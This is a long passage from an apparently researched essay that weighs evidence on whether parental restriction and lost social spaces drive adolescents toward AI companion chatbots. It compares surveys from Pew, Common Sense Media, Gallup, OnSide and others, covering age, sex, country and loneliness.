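- Cautious parents may set a tight limit on roaming and also turn down sleepovers, refuse lifts and discourage visitors. Relaxing the one rule would then change little.
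- Anxious or shy children may not ask to go out. Their parents have no reason to extend a limit that nobody is testing, and the children would see few friends whatever the limit was.
- On a dangerous street, parents keep their children in and so do the neighbours.
- Friends may come first. A teenager with a close friend on the other side of town has a reason to go there, and parents often grant permission for a particular trip.

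Maturity could also explain the finding about age. Parents let children go further as they come to trust them, so a child's roaming limit partly reflects maturity, and probably does so better than age. Maturity also helps children make and keep friends. If so, children with the same limit are about equally mature, and comparing them would shrink the effect of age even if the limit itself did nothing.

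Some of the gap is probably still causal, since teenagers who aren't allowed to go to the park can't easily meet friends there. But they can have friends round, and the data are also roughly consistent with the rules accounting for an hour of the difference and temperament for the rest. To separate the effects of rules and temperament, researchers would have to follow the same adolescents over time or get some randomly chosen parents to relax their rules.

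### Phones as the rival explanation

Twenge and Haidt blame the smartphone for much of the change. In their 2021 New York Times essay, excerpted in Hot Air's *This is our chance to pull teens out of the smartphone trap* (2021), they argue that loneliness was fairly stable from 2000 to 2012 and then rose in every region at once, which suggests a global cause. Parents in dozens of countries did not tighten their rules in the same six years, but their children got smartphones in about that period. In an article on the CHC website, Twenge said a worldwide increase is "exactly what you'd expect to see" if phones were the cause.

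The timing is less exact than that suggests. PISA did not include these questions between 2003 and 2012, so the "stable" period has a nine-year gap in the data. The eighth graders' outings and the comparison with the late 1980s also show that time with friends began to fall before smartphones existed, so phones may have sped up the decline but can't have started it.

Cross-country differences give Twenge more support. The National Education Policy Center reproduces a 2025 analysis in which she divided 36 countries by how long students use devices for leisure during the school day. Loneliness at school rose steeply in countries where they used them a lot and much less in the others. She proposes that students who look at a screen during lunch and breaks don't talk to each other. This fits PISA's question, which is about loneliness at school, where students are among dozens of people their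 own age however much freedom their parents give them after school. Still, countries that let students use phones at lunch may differ in other ways, such as how strict their schools are.

The same comparison counts against lost freedom as a cause of the rise, because loneliness also rose in countries where children have a lot of freedom to roam. Finland, Germany, Norway, Sweden, Japan and Denmark gave children the most freedom in the 16-country study by Shaw and colleagues. All six are among the OECD's 38 members, and school loneliness rose in all 37 members with data, so it rose in at least five of the six. Haidt and Twenge found that loneliness roughly doubled in Europe, where five of these countries are, and rose by about half in East Asia.

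Critics of the phone explanation usually argue that if phones kept adolescents from their friends, the heaviest users would see their friends least, and they don't. In the 2019 study, adolescents who used social media more also saw more of other people in person. Twenge answers, in the essay that the World Economic Forum republished, that the displacement happens across whole groups. She imagines a group of friends who all join Instagram. The outgoing ones still meet and post most often, but the whole group meets less because some contact has moved online.

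The argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because data on individuals can no longer refute it. Researchers have to compare whole generations or countries instead, and those differ in many other ways. The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* for Nature in 2024, objected that most studies of social media and mental health find no effect, or small and mixed ones. Where researchers do find a link over time, she argued, it is often that young people who are already struggling use the platforms more.

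Recent improvements complicate both sides' arguments. Loneliness at school fell between 2022 and 2025 while phones remained everywhere, and *Young People's Mental Health Is Improving. Tech Alarmists Take Note* (Brown, 2025) makes a similar point about falling depression and anxiety. Twenge could reply that OECD's *Student school life and beyond* records a slight fall in the time students spent on digital devices since 2022, but that seems too small to explain an improvement in 48 school systems. Recovery from the pandemic probably explains more.

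### Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund on lost independence

The psychologist Peter Gray, the anthropologist David Lancy and the psychologist David Bjorklund made the strongest scholarly case that lost freedom harms children in the Journal of Pediatrics in 2023. They argued that a main cause of worsening mental health among American children is a decades-long decline in chances to play, roam and do things without adults in charge. In their view, independent activity gives children immediate pleasure and gradually teaches them that they can deal with problems themselves, which protects them against later anxiety and depression.

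Their evidence is mostly of two kinds. The first is that children's independence fell over the same decades in which anxiety, depression and suicide among the young rose, but much else changed in American family life after the 1960s. The second is that children who have more independence tend to be in better mental health. This has the same problem as the Institute for Family Studies survey, since parents give confident children more freedom.

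Haidt agrees with much of this, and he and Gray are both co-founders of Let Grow, but they disagree about phones. Haidt argues that the loss of play left children vulnerable, but that it cannot explain why their mental health deteriorated so suddenly in the early 2010s. Gray doubts that phones and social media are the main cause.

The timing favors Haidt's argument, because the steepest measured loss of freedom, among English primary school children, came before 1990. Gray and his co-authors can allow for a delay, since a child who never learns to cope alone may not suffer for it until the teenage years. But children who were 7 to 11 in 1990 were teenagers by the mid-1990s, 15 years or more before the rise in loneliness after 2012. American data also fit Gray's explanation poorly. The teenage suicide rate fell substantially between the early 1990s and 2007, and there is no sign that American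 parents were giving their children more freedom in those years.

The argument is also about mental health in general, so it only indirectly supports the idea that restricting teenagers' freedom drives them to chatbots. A teenager who never learned to handle a quarrel with a friend might well prefer a companion that never quarrels. On that view, the harm comes from a lack of practice, and the teenager need not be lonely.

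### How much of the trend restriction can explain

A rough calculation puts an upper limit on how much time with friends adolescents have lost to confinement. If the share of American adolescents who may not leave the home or yard had risen by 20 percentage points over the past 20 years, and confinement reduced each one's time with friends by three hours a week (the top of the range in the Institute for Family Studies data), the average adolescent would have lost 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 hours a week. That is about a fifth of the nearly three hours a week that the Time Use Survey recorded for 15- to 24-year-olds.

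Both assumptions are generous. The clearest measured loss of freedom among adolescents, in going out after dark in Germany, was only 13 percentage points over 20 years. Using three hours also means attributing the whole gap between confined and free teenagers to the rules.

Restriction would affect loneliness mainly by reducing time with friends. If the fall in time with friends caused half of the rise in loneliness, a high estimate given how weakly the two are connected, restriction would explain about a tenth of the rise. The true share for 2012 to 2018 is probably smaller, since loneliness also rose in countries where children roam freely, and PISA measured it at school, where parents' rules hardly apply.

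The limit applies to the change over time. Restriction could matter more in explaining which adolescents are lonely now. A boy in a village with no bus may be lonely because of it, even if villages had no buses in 1990 either. The estimate could also be too low if phones do more harm to adolescents who have nowhere to go. Adolescents who aren't allowed to leave the house have less reason to put the phone away, because they can't go to see a friend instead.

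## How many adolescents use companion chatbots, and which ones

Published estimates of the share of adolescents who use chatbots for company run from under 3% to over 70%. The surveys conflict less than that range suggests, because the researchers counted different things among different groups of people.

### The main surveys

The highest figure, 72%, comes from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. The lowest comes from a study of 24,132 students in England, published in October 2026, in which 2.7% had used general-purpose AI for mental health support.

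Most other estimates fall well within those limits. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, a report for the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In *Adolescents’ Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support*, Myers, Kouros and colleagues (2026) found a much higher figure among pupils at eight American school campuses.

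Two of the surveys come from the Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports the first, which covered teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France. The Lab ran the second with the polling company Gallup in 16 countries. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026) gives its sample and dates, and *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) gives the fullest account of its findings. The Christian youth organisation Young Life ran a similar survey in 11 countries, according to *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026).

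| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,060 Americans aged 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Myers and colleagues | 2,458 American pupils aged 11–18, late 2025 | Used a chatbot for social or emotional support | 49.5% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users |
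| Young Life (Crossmap News) | Adolescents and young adults in 11 countries, 2026 | Say they have an AI companion | Over a third |
| Gallup (Gault) | 15,925 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries, May–August 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Bickham and colleagues | About 3,000 chatbot users aged 13–17, November–December 2025 | Often or almost always use chatbots for companionship | US 31%, Brazil 34%, France 14% |
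| Pew, 2026 | Americans aged 13–17 | Used chatbots for casual conversation; for emotional support | 16%; 12% |
| English student study, 2026 | 24,132 students | Used general-purpose AI for mental health support | 2.7% |

Some of the sponsors have a commercial stake in the subject. Google paid for the three-country survey, and according to the consent form in the Digital Wellness Lab's questionnaire, lead researcher David Bickham has also done paid consulting for Google. The launch page for the 16-country report, Gallup's *Boston Children's Hospital*, includes the social media company Pinterest in its full title. Common Sense Media campaigns against companion products for minors. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check what respondents answered before trusting a headline.

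### Why the figures differ so much

The biggest difference is in what the researchers counted. Common Sense Media's 72% includes anyone who had tried a "digital friend or character", even once for fun, so it is a poor estimate of how many teenagers have an AI friend. The English figure of 2.7% includes only students who went to a general-purpose chatbot with their mental health in mind, so it is a poor estimate of companion use. It could leave out a girl who talks to an invented boyfriend on Character.AI every night, since she isn't using a general-purpose chatbot and may not think of the conversations as mental health support.

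Small changes in wording also matter. Gault reports the Gallup result both as young people who "had an AI companion" and as those who had used AI as a companion. The first sounds like a lasting relationship, but the second could include someone who had a single conversation.

A broad definition produces a high figure for adults too. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Parental limits on going out don't explain why these adults do so, and some adolescents presumably talk to chatbots for the same reasons.

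In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 72% of adolescents had tried an AI companion, but only 52% used one regularly, meaning at least a few times a month. Many of those regular users used it as a tool or for entertainment.

The percentages also have different bases. Common Sense Media's 37% in 2026 is the share of AI users aged 9 to 17 who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. Since 86% of the children used AI, that is about 32% of the whole age group (0.37 × 0.86). About three quarters of the pupils in Myers and colleagues' survey had used a chatbot, so if the survey's 49.5% is a share of those users, it is about 37% of all pupils.

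Bickham and colleagues included only teenagers who had already used a chatbot, and 31% of them often used chatbots for companionship. If three quarters of American teenagers have used a chatbot, that would be about 23% of all American teenagers. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that only 16% had ever used one even for casual conversation, since fewer people should do something often than have ever done it.

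The likely explanation is the sample. Bickham and colleagues recruited through a commercial network of paid online survey-takers, who probably spend more time online than most teenagers. The American sample also has a high share of homeschooled teenagers, at 10%. Myers and colleagues surveyed whole schools, which avoids the first problem. But only 53% of eligible pupils completed the questionnaire, and those with something to say about chatbots may have been more willing to take part.

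Between an eighth and a third of US adolescents have probably used a chatbot to talk about feelings or for company. The lower end comes from Pew's figure for emotional support, and the upper end from Common Sense Media's 2026 figure. The share who regularly treat a chatbot as a friend is probably smaller, since only 9% described their use that way in 2025.

Reliance is harder to count, because hardly any of these surveys measured it for companionship in particular. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, one in five AI users, or about 17% of all the children, said it would be hard to go a month without AI. In the three-country survey, 32% of American, 24% of French and 17% of Brazilian chatbot users agreed that they used chatbots too much. Both questions cover homework as well as companionship. Brazilians were the least likely to say they used chatbots too much, even though they were the heaviest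 users. Whether teenagers think they use something "too much" probably depends on how worried people around them are about it, and American teenagers were the most worried about AI in general.

### Which chatbots they use

Adolescents use general-purpose chatbots far more than specialised companion apps. In a Pew survey from autumn 2025, 59% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI. Common Sense Media also found in 2026 that more children named ChatGPT as their most-used AI than any other.

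Other chatbots are built into apps that teenagers already have, such as Snapchat, where they can message friends and also find the My AI chatbot. The Digital Wellness Lab asked about chatbots on WhatsApp, Instagram, Snapchat and X, as well as 13 separate services, only four of which are known mainly as companions.

Knowing which chatbot a teenager uses isn't enough to tell what they use it for. A 16-year-old Brazilian girl told Bickham and colleagues that she had asked ChatGPT to write her replies to a boy she liked, because she couldn't talk to him properly herself. She was using a general-purpose chatbot for help with a human relationship.

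At least two thirds of teenagers in each country described the chatbots they use often as warm, and in France and the United States about three quarters or more called them nonjudgmental. These qualities may attract teenagers who are lonely, but also those who have friends and would rather not tell them about a particular problem.

### Age, sex and country

Myers and colleagues found that pupils in grades six to eight, typically aged 11 to 13, used chatbots for social and emotional support more often than those aged 14 to 18. The younger pupils also had a more positive view of AI as an aid to wellbeing. Younger adolescents have less freedom to go out, so the pattern fits the restriction account, but it would also appear if they were simply more trusting.

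The average age of first use in the same study was 12.75, but this largely reflects when chatbots became available and how old the respondents were, rather than adolescent development. An 18-year-old who answered in late 2025 was already about 15 when ChatGPT came out, while an 11-year-old could only report a first use at 11 or younger. The average will probably fall as children who grew up with chatbots get older.

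In the United States, boys use chatbots for company more than girls do. Among the American chatbot users in the three-country survey, the gaps were:

| Share who agree or do this frequently | Boys (%) | Girls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for companionship | 39 | 24 |
| Express thoughts and feelings to them | 35 | 26 |
| Role-play scenarios | 40 | 23 |
| Think a chatbot can serve as a friend | 46 | 33 |

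The odds that a boy frequently used chatbots for companionship (the number who did for every one who didn't) were about twice the odds for a girl, which is a moderate gap. Bickham and colleagues found almost no statistically significant differences between boys and girls in Brazil and France.

In Myers and colleagues' survey, girls were more likely than boys to share mental health concerns with AI, so sex differences in chatbot use depend on the purpose. Boys may use chatbots more for banter, games and companionship, and girls more when they have a problem.

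American boys use chatbots for companionship more than girls do, although girls worldwide feel lonely more often than boys. This doesn't fit well with the view that loneliness is the main reason adolescents seek a chatbot's company. The gap may exist because American boys spend more of their time alone, or because boys use new technology more in general. American boys also used AI more than girls did for research and for making things, which suggests that at least part of the companionship gap is unrelated to their social lives.

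Use of chatbots for companionship varies more by country than by sex. Brazilian teenagers were two to three times as likely as French ones to use chatbots frequently for companionship, and 48% of Brazilian teenagers thought a chatbot could serve as a friend, compared with 38% of American and 21% of French teenagers. Gallup's survey found a similar spread in general AI use. About 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the UK used AI at least daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and around 35% in Japan and Italy.

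The Brazilian respondents in the three-country survey were fairly privileged, though, with 58% living in a major capital and 56% attending a private school. The French sample was much more rural, and 35% lived in villages. Some of the difference between Brazil and France may therefore be a difference between urban and rural teenagers.

Young people's ratings of their AI companions vary even more. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship high in quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was medium. Gallup warned that people may expect different things from a chatbot and from a friend, so a high rating doesn't mean the chatbot is as good as a good friend.

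There is much less evidence on how chatbot use varies with disadvantage. The Digital Wellness Lab asked American teenagers how well off their families were and how educated their parents were, but its published findings concentrate on country, sex and frequency of use. Antipov reports that Gallup's researchers stressed family, safety at home and money as influences on young people's friendships and wellbeing, not on their chatbot use. Poorer adolescents might use free chatbots more because they can't afford activities or counselling, or less because they have worse devices, and these surveys don't show which effect is larger.

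### Most users have friends

Most adolescents still have friends, spend more time with them than with chatbots, and prefer them. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions. In Gallup's survey, 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and respondents considered their in-person friendships their strongest.

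Most of the young people who had used AI as a companion also had a strong in-person friendship. Only 7% of all the young people lacked one, while 33% had used AI as a companion. Even if everyone in the 7% were a companion user, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users.

Adolescents with friends may still be lonely, and the minority without friends may use chatbots differently from everyone else. A 13-year-old Brazilian boy told the Digital Wellness Lab that he asked AI about physical and emotional feelings because "my parents work a lot and I don't have friends". Surveys that count him together with someone who tried a chatbot once can hide the group that matters most to the claim that shrinking offline social space drives reliance on AI companions.

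About 37% of Gallup's respondents had friends they knew only online, and these young people were more likely to use AI for companionship. They may find a chatbot less strange because they are comfortable with friendships conducted by text, or they may go online for friends because they lack them nearby. The researchers noted that the pattern does not establish whether AI companions add to human relationships or replace them.

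People can also find a chatbot easier to talk to without preferring it. Among Americans who used chatbots every day, 65% said that talking to theirs was easier or more comfortable than talking to a real person. In Young Life's survey, most of those with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Displacement depends on whether they then stop confiding in people. In the three-country survey, at least half of the teenagers who asked chatbots for personal advice had also asked a parent or a friend about the same thing.

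### The link with loneliness

Adolescents who use AI more, or use it for company, tend to be lonelier. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who rarely or never used it. That is a sizeable gap for a survey of this kind, but feeling lonely "some of the time" is a low bar for a teenager, and 46% of daily users did not meet it.

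Age could explain some of the gap. The survey covered children from 9 to 17, and the older ones are probably more likely both to use AI every day and to feel lonely. The figures also cover all uses of AI, including homework, so they are only indirect evidence about companionship.

In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness than those who did not. According to Gault, the survey could not establish whether loneliness leads young people to AI, the AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the connection.

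Common Sense Media's researchers likewise left the direction of their result open, but its founder, James Steyer, was less careful. When the 2025 survey came out, he described "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines", according to Fox News. The survey doesn't support this, since four in five companion users spent more time with friends than with AI companions.

In the three-country survey, 57% of daily users in the United States said that interacting with their chatbot made them feel less lonely, compared with 27% of less frequent users. The shares were 57% and 32% in Brazil, and 41% and 24% in France. This fits the idea that lonely adolescents use chatbots for relief, and would explain why they come back. But someone can feel better during a conversation and be no less lonely a month later, and only studies that follow people over time can detect this.

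The Digital Wellness Lab collected data that could address the question more directly. Its questionnaire included a short loneliness scale, which asks how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others, and four questions on social nervousness. Comparing the companionship answers of equally nervous teenagers who differed in loneliness would have shown whether shyness accounts for the link, but the published findings don't include that comparison.

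Bickham and colleagues suggest that adolescents may begin using chatbots for schoolwork and move on to personal matters as they gain experience, so a teenager could come to confide in a chatbot without being lonely. French and American teenagers used chatbots for searching and research about equally often, but the French, who had mostly started later, used them much less for personal purposes. In all three countries, daily users were more likely than others to have emotional conversations with their chatbots.

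The Brazilian data count against a simple link between how long teenagers have used chatbots and whether they use them for companionship. Only 32% of the Brazilian teenagers had used chatbots for a year or more, compared with 47% of the Americans, yet the Brazilians used them for companionship at least as often. How often teenagers use a chatbot may matter more than how long they have used it, but the direction of causation would still be unclear, because someone who finds a chatbot comforting will use it more often.

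Chatbots are one of several options for lonely young people. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents said they often or always scrolled through online content when lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Strong in-person friendships were associated with less loneliness overall, but the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. If limited social lives are pushing adolescents towards screens for comfort, most of them were already using TikTok and Instagram for this, so chatbots compete with those platforms as well as with friends.

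## Whether adolescents with less freedom rely on companions more

Lonely adolescents are more likely than others to use chatbots for company, and adolescents who are not allowed to go far from home see their friends somewhat less. Neither finding shows that confined adolescents use chatbots more, since they could spend their time in other ways, such as watching television with family. No published study appears to have measured freedom, meeting places and companion use in the same adolescents over time, so the evidence comes from surveys that cover parts of the question.

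### What a direct test would measure

According to the restriction account, adolescents lose freedom first, then company, and then come to rely on chatbots. To check this order, researchers would need to survey the same adolescents at least three times. They could start with 13-year-olds who were equally lonely but had different amounts of freedom, and see whether those with less freedom were lonelier at 14 and relied more on chatbots at 15. Nearly everyone gains freedom with age, so they would have to compare adolescents of the same age.

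Researchers would also need to ask about device rules. A strict parent may keep a child in and take away the phone at night, which would reduce chatbot use among confined adolescents and hide any effect of confinement. Another parent may keep a child in but provide a tablet, which could increase chatbot use.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared what parents and teenagers write about AI companions on Reddit. Their accounts differed, and the paper argues that the differences depend on what parents can observe. A survey that relied on parents, as most of the Institute for Family Studies data did, would therefore miss a good deal of companion use. Surveys should ask adolescents about their own chatbot use, and ask both adolescents and parents about freedom, because English parents reported less freedom for their children than the children themselves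 did.

The closest research on reliance itself also uses Reddit. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts relevant to teenagers. Users described chatbots as a comfort and a way to rehearse relationships, but also described emotional dependence, chatbots taking the place of people, and trouble at school. These posts are good evidence that reliance happens, but they can't show whether it happens more to adolescents with little freedom, because the researchers didn't measure freedom and people who post about their chatbot on Reddit are unlikely to be typical.

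### What adolescents in England gave as their reasons

YouGov surveyed 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 in England about loneliness and AI in August and September 2025 for OnSide's *Generation Isolation 2025* (2025). The 34% who reported high or very high loneliness said what caused it. The 39% who had turned to AI for advice, support or company said what they wanted from it and why they had used it instead of talking to someone. The published percentages for these answers are shares of those two groups, and the last column below converts them into shares of everyone surveyed.

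| Answer | Who gave a reason | Share of that group (%) | Share of all respondents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely because there are too few places to be social | Highly lonely | 24 | 8 |
| Lonely because a parent or carer won't let them do things with others | Highly lonely | 12 | 4 |
| Used AI for company | AI users | 12 | 5 |
| Used AI because it is quicker than talking to someone | AI users | 51 | 20 |
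| Used AI because it is easier than talking to a real person | AI users | 19 | 7 |
| Used AI because they had nobody else to talk to | AI users | 6 | 2 |

Parents' rules were the least common of the ten specific causes of loneliness that OnSide lists. Lonely adolescents blamed a shortage of places twice as often, and 28% said there was not enough to do. Trouble with friends was the most common answer, with 55% naming a broken friendship, being left out or difficulty making new friends. Some of these answers may be due to a lack of places, because a boy who has nowhere to meet people may say that he finds it hard to make friends.

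The reasons for using AI are harder to interpret because 59% of the AI users had wanted help with schoolwork. "Quicker" is a natural reason to ask a chatbot about an essay, but it doesn't explain much about why a lonely person would open one at night. The 6% with nobody else to talk to could make up as much as half of the smaller group who wanted company.

OnSide's list of reasons includes none about being kept at home or having nowhere to go. Few adolescents might have picked such a reason anyway, since people usually give the immediate reason for what they do. A girl who is bored because she can't go out may truthfully answer that the chatbot is fun, as 35% of the AI users did. American companion users gave similar answers in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, with 30% citing entertainment and 28% curiosity, according to The Express Tribune. These answers count against the idea that most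 users are desperate for company, but we can learn little from them about the underlying causes.

Some news reports overstated the share of young AI users in England who had nobody else to talk to. AFP's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025) put it at one in ten, as did Khaleej Times. OnSide's figure is 6%, which The Independent reported correctly. The 10% in OnSide's report is the share who did not want to burden others, so AFP may have taken the wrong line from the list. The difference matters here because someone who worries about burdening others does have others to talk to.

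Nominet's *AI and young people's Everyday lives*, a survey of 8- to 17-year-olds in the UK, suggests that privacy matters more than an absence of people. It found that 14% used AI to talk about things they didn't feel they could talk to anyone else about, and 12% used it for friendship or companionship. Even adolescents with many friends may have secrets they can't share with any of them.

OnSide's totals don't show whether young people with fewer places to go are more likely to use AI for company. About 410 of its 5,035 respondents were lonely and blamed a lack of places, and about 240 had used AI for company. The overlap between these groups could be anywhere from zero to all 240. OnSide could settle this by publishing how many people gave both answers. It could also compare the 20% of respondents who had no safe place to belong outside home and school with the rest. If that 20% had been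 twice as likely as others to use AI for company, about 80 of them would have done so, compared with about 47 if having a place made no difference. A survey of this size could detect that gap.

The totals do show that most adolescents without a safe place had not sought company from AI. The 20% without one come to about 1,000 people, so even if everyone who sought company from AI were among them, at least three quarters of the group had not done so.

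Publicity from OnSide's youth centres overstates the survey data. Empower Youth Zones, a charity in its network, warned in pro-manchester's *Generation AI-lone* (2025) that growing digital dependence and a lack of real-life social spaces were driving loneliness. The survey shows only that a quarter of lonely adolescents named too few places as one of several causes. OnSide itself describes only a risk that AI will fill the gap.

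### Screens as a fallback

The most developed version of the restriction account comes from Skenazy, Rausch and Haidt, who first published it in The Atlantic in August 2025. They argue that since the 1980s parents have grown more afraid of what might happen to unsupervised children, and have replaced free play with adult-led activities. But adults can't supervise all of children's spare time, so devices fill the rest. The phone is the one place left where children can be with friends without adult supervision. On this view, children use screens as a fallback and would use them less if they had something better to do.

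Their evidence is a survey of 522 American children aged 8 to 12, which The Harris Poll carried out with Haidt and his team in March 2025. Of the children, 62% had not walked or cycled anywhere without an adult, 61% had not made plans with friends without adult help, and 45% had not walked down a different shop aisle from their parents. Asked for their favourite way to spend time with friends, 45% chose activities that adults don't organise, 30% chose organised ones and 25% chose going online. Nearly three quarters said they would spend less time online if they had more friends nearby to play with, according to After Babel.

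The poll makes it plausible that many children would like to be outdoors more. As evidence about why adolescents rely on companion chatbots, it has several weaknesses:

- The children are younger than most companion users. An 8-year-old who may not go to the park alone is in a different position from a 15-year-old who may go there but has nobody to meet.
- The questions are mostly about screens in general, including games such as Roblox that children play with friends.
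- Wishes are not behaviour. Children were agreeing with a ready-made statement about what they would do, and it is easy to agree that one would rather play outside. A child who says so may still pick up the tablet when a friend rings the bell.
- A quarter of the children preferred to meet their friends online even when the alternative was playing in person without adults, so a fallback can't be the whole explanation for them.

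In the poll, 31% of the children had talked to a chatbot, but the published findings don't show whether these were the children with the least freedom. Comparing chatbot use by level of freedom would be rough with 522 children, but it would be a more direct test than anything in the essay. Skenazy, Rausch and Haidt mention AI only at the end, where they predict that Silicon Valley will offer children ever more sophisticated AI "friends" if nothing changes, which the poll doesn't test.

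Two of the three also helped to found Let Grow, so the conclusion suits their cause. Their strongest point, which the poll barely covers, is that telling a child to go outside does little good if no other children are there. A family that relaxes its rules on its own may gain nothing, and the freedom of an adolescent's friends may matter as much as the adolescent's own. A study that measured only each respondent's freedom would miss this, and could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that freedom made no difference.

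### Neighbourhood, age and distress

Comparing adolescents in different surroundings is a cheaper substitute for following them over time. If confinement pushed children online, the places where they have least freedom should also be the places where they do most online. The Harris Poll's figures for urban, suburban and rural children don't show this consistently:

| Share of 8- to 12-year-olds who | Urban (%) | Suburban (%) | Rural (%) |
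|---|---|---|---|
| Have not walked in a different shop aisle from their parents | 56 | 44 | 37 |
| Have not talked with a neighbour without their parents | 51 | 61 | 56 |
| Have chatted with strangers online | 28 | 17 | 25 |

City children look the most confined in shops and are the most likely to chat with strangers online. Suburban children look the most confined on the question about neighbours, but they are the least likely to chat with strangers. Rural children have the most freedom in shops, yet they are nearly as likely as city children to chat with strangers. The groups are small, so gaps of a few points may be chance.

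Pressat's *Generation AI-lone* (2025) reports that 48% of young Londoners turned to AI for advice, support or company, against 38% of young people in the North West of England. London has far more public transport than most of the country, so its adolescents are not obviously the most cut off. However, most of this use is for schoolwork and everyday information, and the regional figures may mainly reflect how quickly people take up new technology. Toscano and colleagues found no link between local parks or walkability and how far American children are allowed to roam, but they did not compare any of these with chatbot use.

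Age gives a better comparison, because older adolescents have much more freedom. For *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026), the polling company Ipsos bva interviewed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in January 2026. In France, 35% of 11- and 12-year-olds used AI for personal or intimate matters, such as advice when they were stressed, sad or in conflict with someone. The share was 38% at 15 and 16, 56% at 17 and 18, and 61% at 23 to 25. Use was highest in this last group, who don't need anyone's permission to go out.

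Part of the rise is because fewer of the youngest children use AI. Dividing by the share of each age group that uses AI puts personal use at about 53% of users at 11 and 12, 41% at 15 and 16, 60% at 17 and 18, and 69% at 23 to 25. There is still no sign that personal use falls as freedom grows. But Myers and colleagues found more social and emotional use among younger American pupils, so the age pattern may differ between countries or kinds of use.

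The French figures suggest another explanation, which is that people find it harder to talk to friends and parents as they get older. At 11 and 12, 81% of respondents found it easy to talk to friends about their problems, and 85% found it easy to talk to their parents. By 23 to 25, these shares had dropped to 57% and 42%. The share who found it easy to talk to an AI stayed close to 50% at every age. The decline is a loss of company in one sense, but curfews or closed youth clubs need not have caused it.

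Anxious adolescents may ask to go out less and also use AI more, so a study of parents' rules that left out anxiety could overstate the rules' effect. Of the young French people whose answers to a standard questionnaire suggested an anxiety disorder, 68% used AI for personal matters, compared with 48% of the whole French sample. Among those with suspected anxiety, 55% found it easy to talk to friends, compared with 74% of the others, and 58% found it easy to talk to AI, compared with 49% of the others.

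Distress alone can lead teenagers to use chatbots. In Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*, 38% of teenagers who had been victims of serious violence had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 23% of those not affected by it. Victims may have less freedom because fear keeps them at home. But the share was 44% among teenagers who had committed serious violence, and they are unlikely to be the most confined. Trauma and a need for anonymous help are more plausible explanations for both groups than a loss of freedom.

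A youth club may offer a trusted adult as well as a place to go. In the 16-country Gallup survey, Gault reports, young people with no friendships of any kind stood out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family. The link remained substantial after the researchers allowed for country, age, gender, how urban the area was and how well the young people got on with their parents. The finding concerns friendship rather than chatbot use, and having no friends may itself make it harder to meet trusted adults. But it suggests that a park and a youth worker are not interchangeable, so researchers should ask about both.

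### Comparing countries

If restriction drives the use of AI companions, adolescents should use them less in countries where they are allowed to move around freely. Shaw and colleagues compared how much freedom countries give children. Germany, Sweden and Japan ranked in the top six, England came seventh, and France, Ireland, Brazil and Italy ranked lower. The comparison did not include the United States, where parents seem strict.

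The table lists these positions beside survey figures on AI use for personal matters (Ipsos bva), AI use for companionship (Bickham and colleagues) and daily AI use (Gallup). Each survey covered different countries, so most cells are empty.

| Country | Freedom to go about alone, 2010–12 | Uses AI for personal matters, ages 11–25 (%) | Often uses chatbots for companionship, chatbot users aged 13–17 (%) | Uses AI daily for any purpose, ages 15–22 (%) |
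|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Top six | 63 | – | – |
| Sweden | Top six | 54 | – | – |
| Japan | Top six | – | – | About 35 |
| UK | Seventh (England) | – | – | About 20 |
| Ireland | Lower | 62 | – | – |
| France | Lower | 48 | 14 | – |
| Brazil | Lower | – | 34 | Almost 40 |
| Italy | Lower | – | – | About 35 |
| United States | Not ranked | – | 31 | About 20 |

The table supports the prediction in only some comparisons. Children had more freedom in Sweden than in Ireland, and young Swedes used AI for personal matters less. Young people in the UK also used AI daily less than those in Brazil and Italy, which both ranked below England for children's freedom. But children had more freedom in Germany than in Ireland or France, and young Germans used AI for personal matters about as much as the Irish and far more than the French. Daily use was about as common in Japan as in Italy, although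 Japanese children had much more freedom. France and Brazil both ranked below England for freedom, but differ widely on AI companionship.

Japan would be the most interesting case, but the available Japanese figures are only loosely related to adolescent companionship, since daily use includes homework. A country's opinion of AI companions is evidently no better a guide to what its young people do. In a YouGov poll reported in The Daily Tribune's *Survey finds generational split over AI companions*, 24% of people in Japan thought AI companions could improve connection and wellbeing, compared with 20% in the United States, 15% in Germany and 9% in Britain. Yet young Germans are among the keenest personal users in Ipsos bva's survey.

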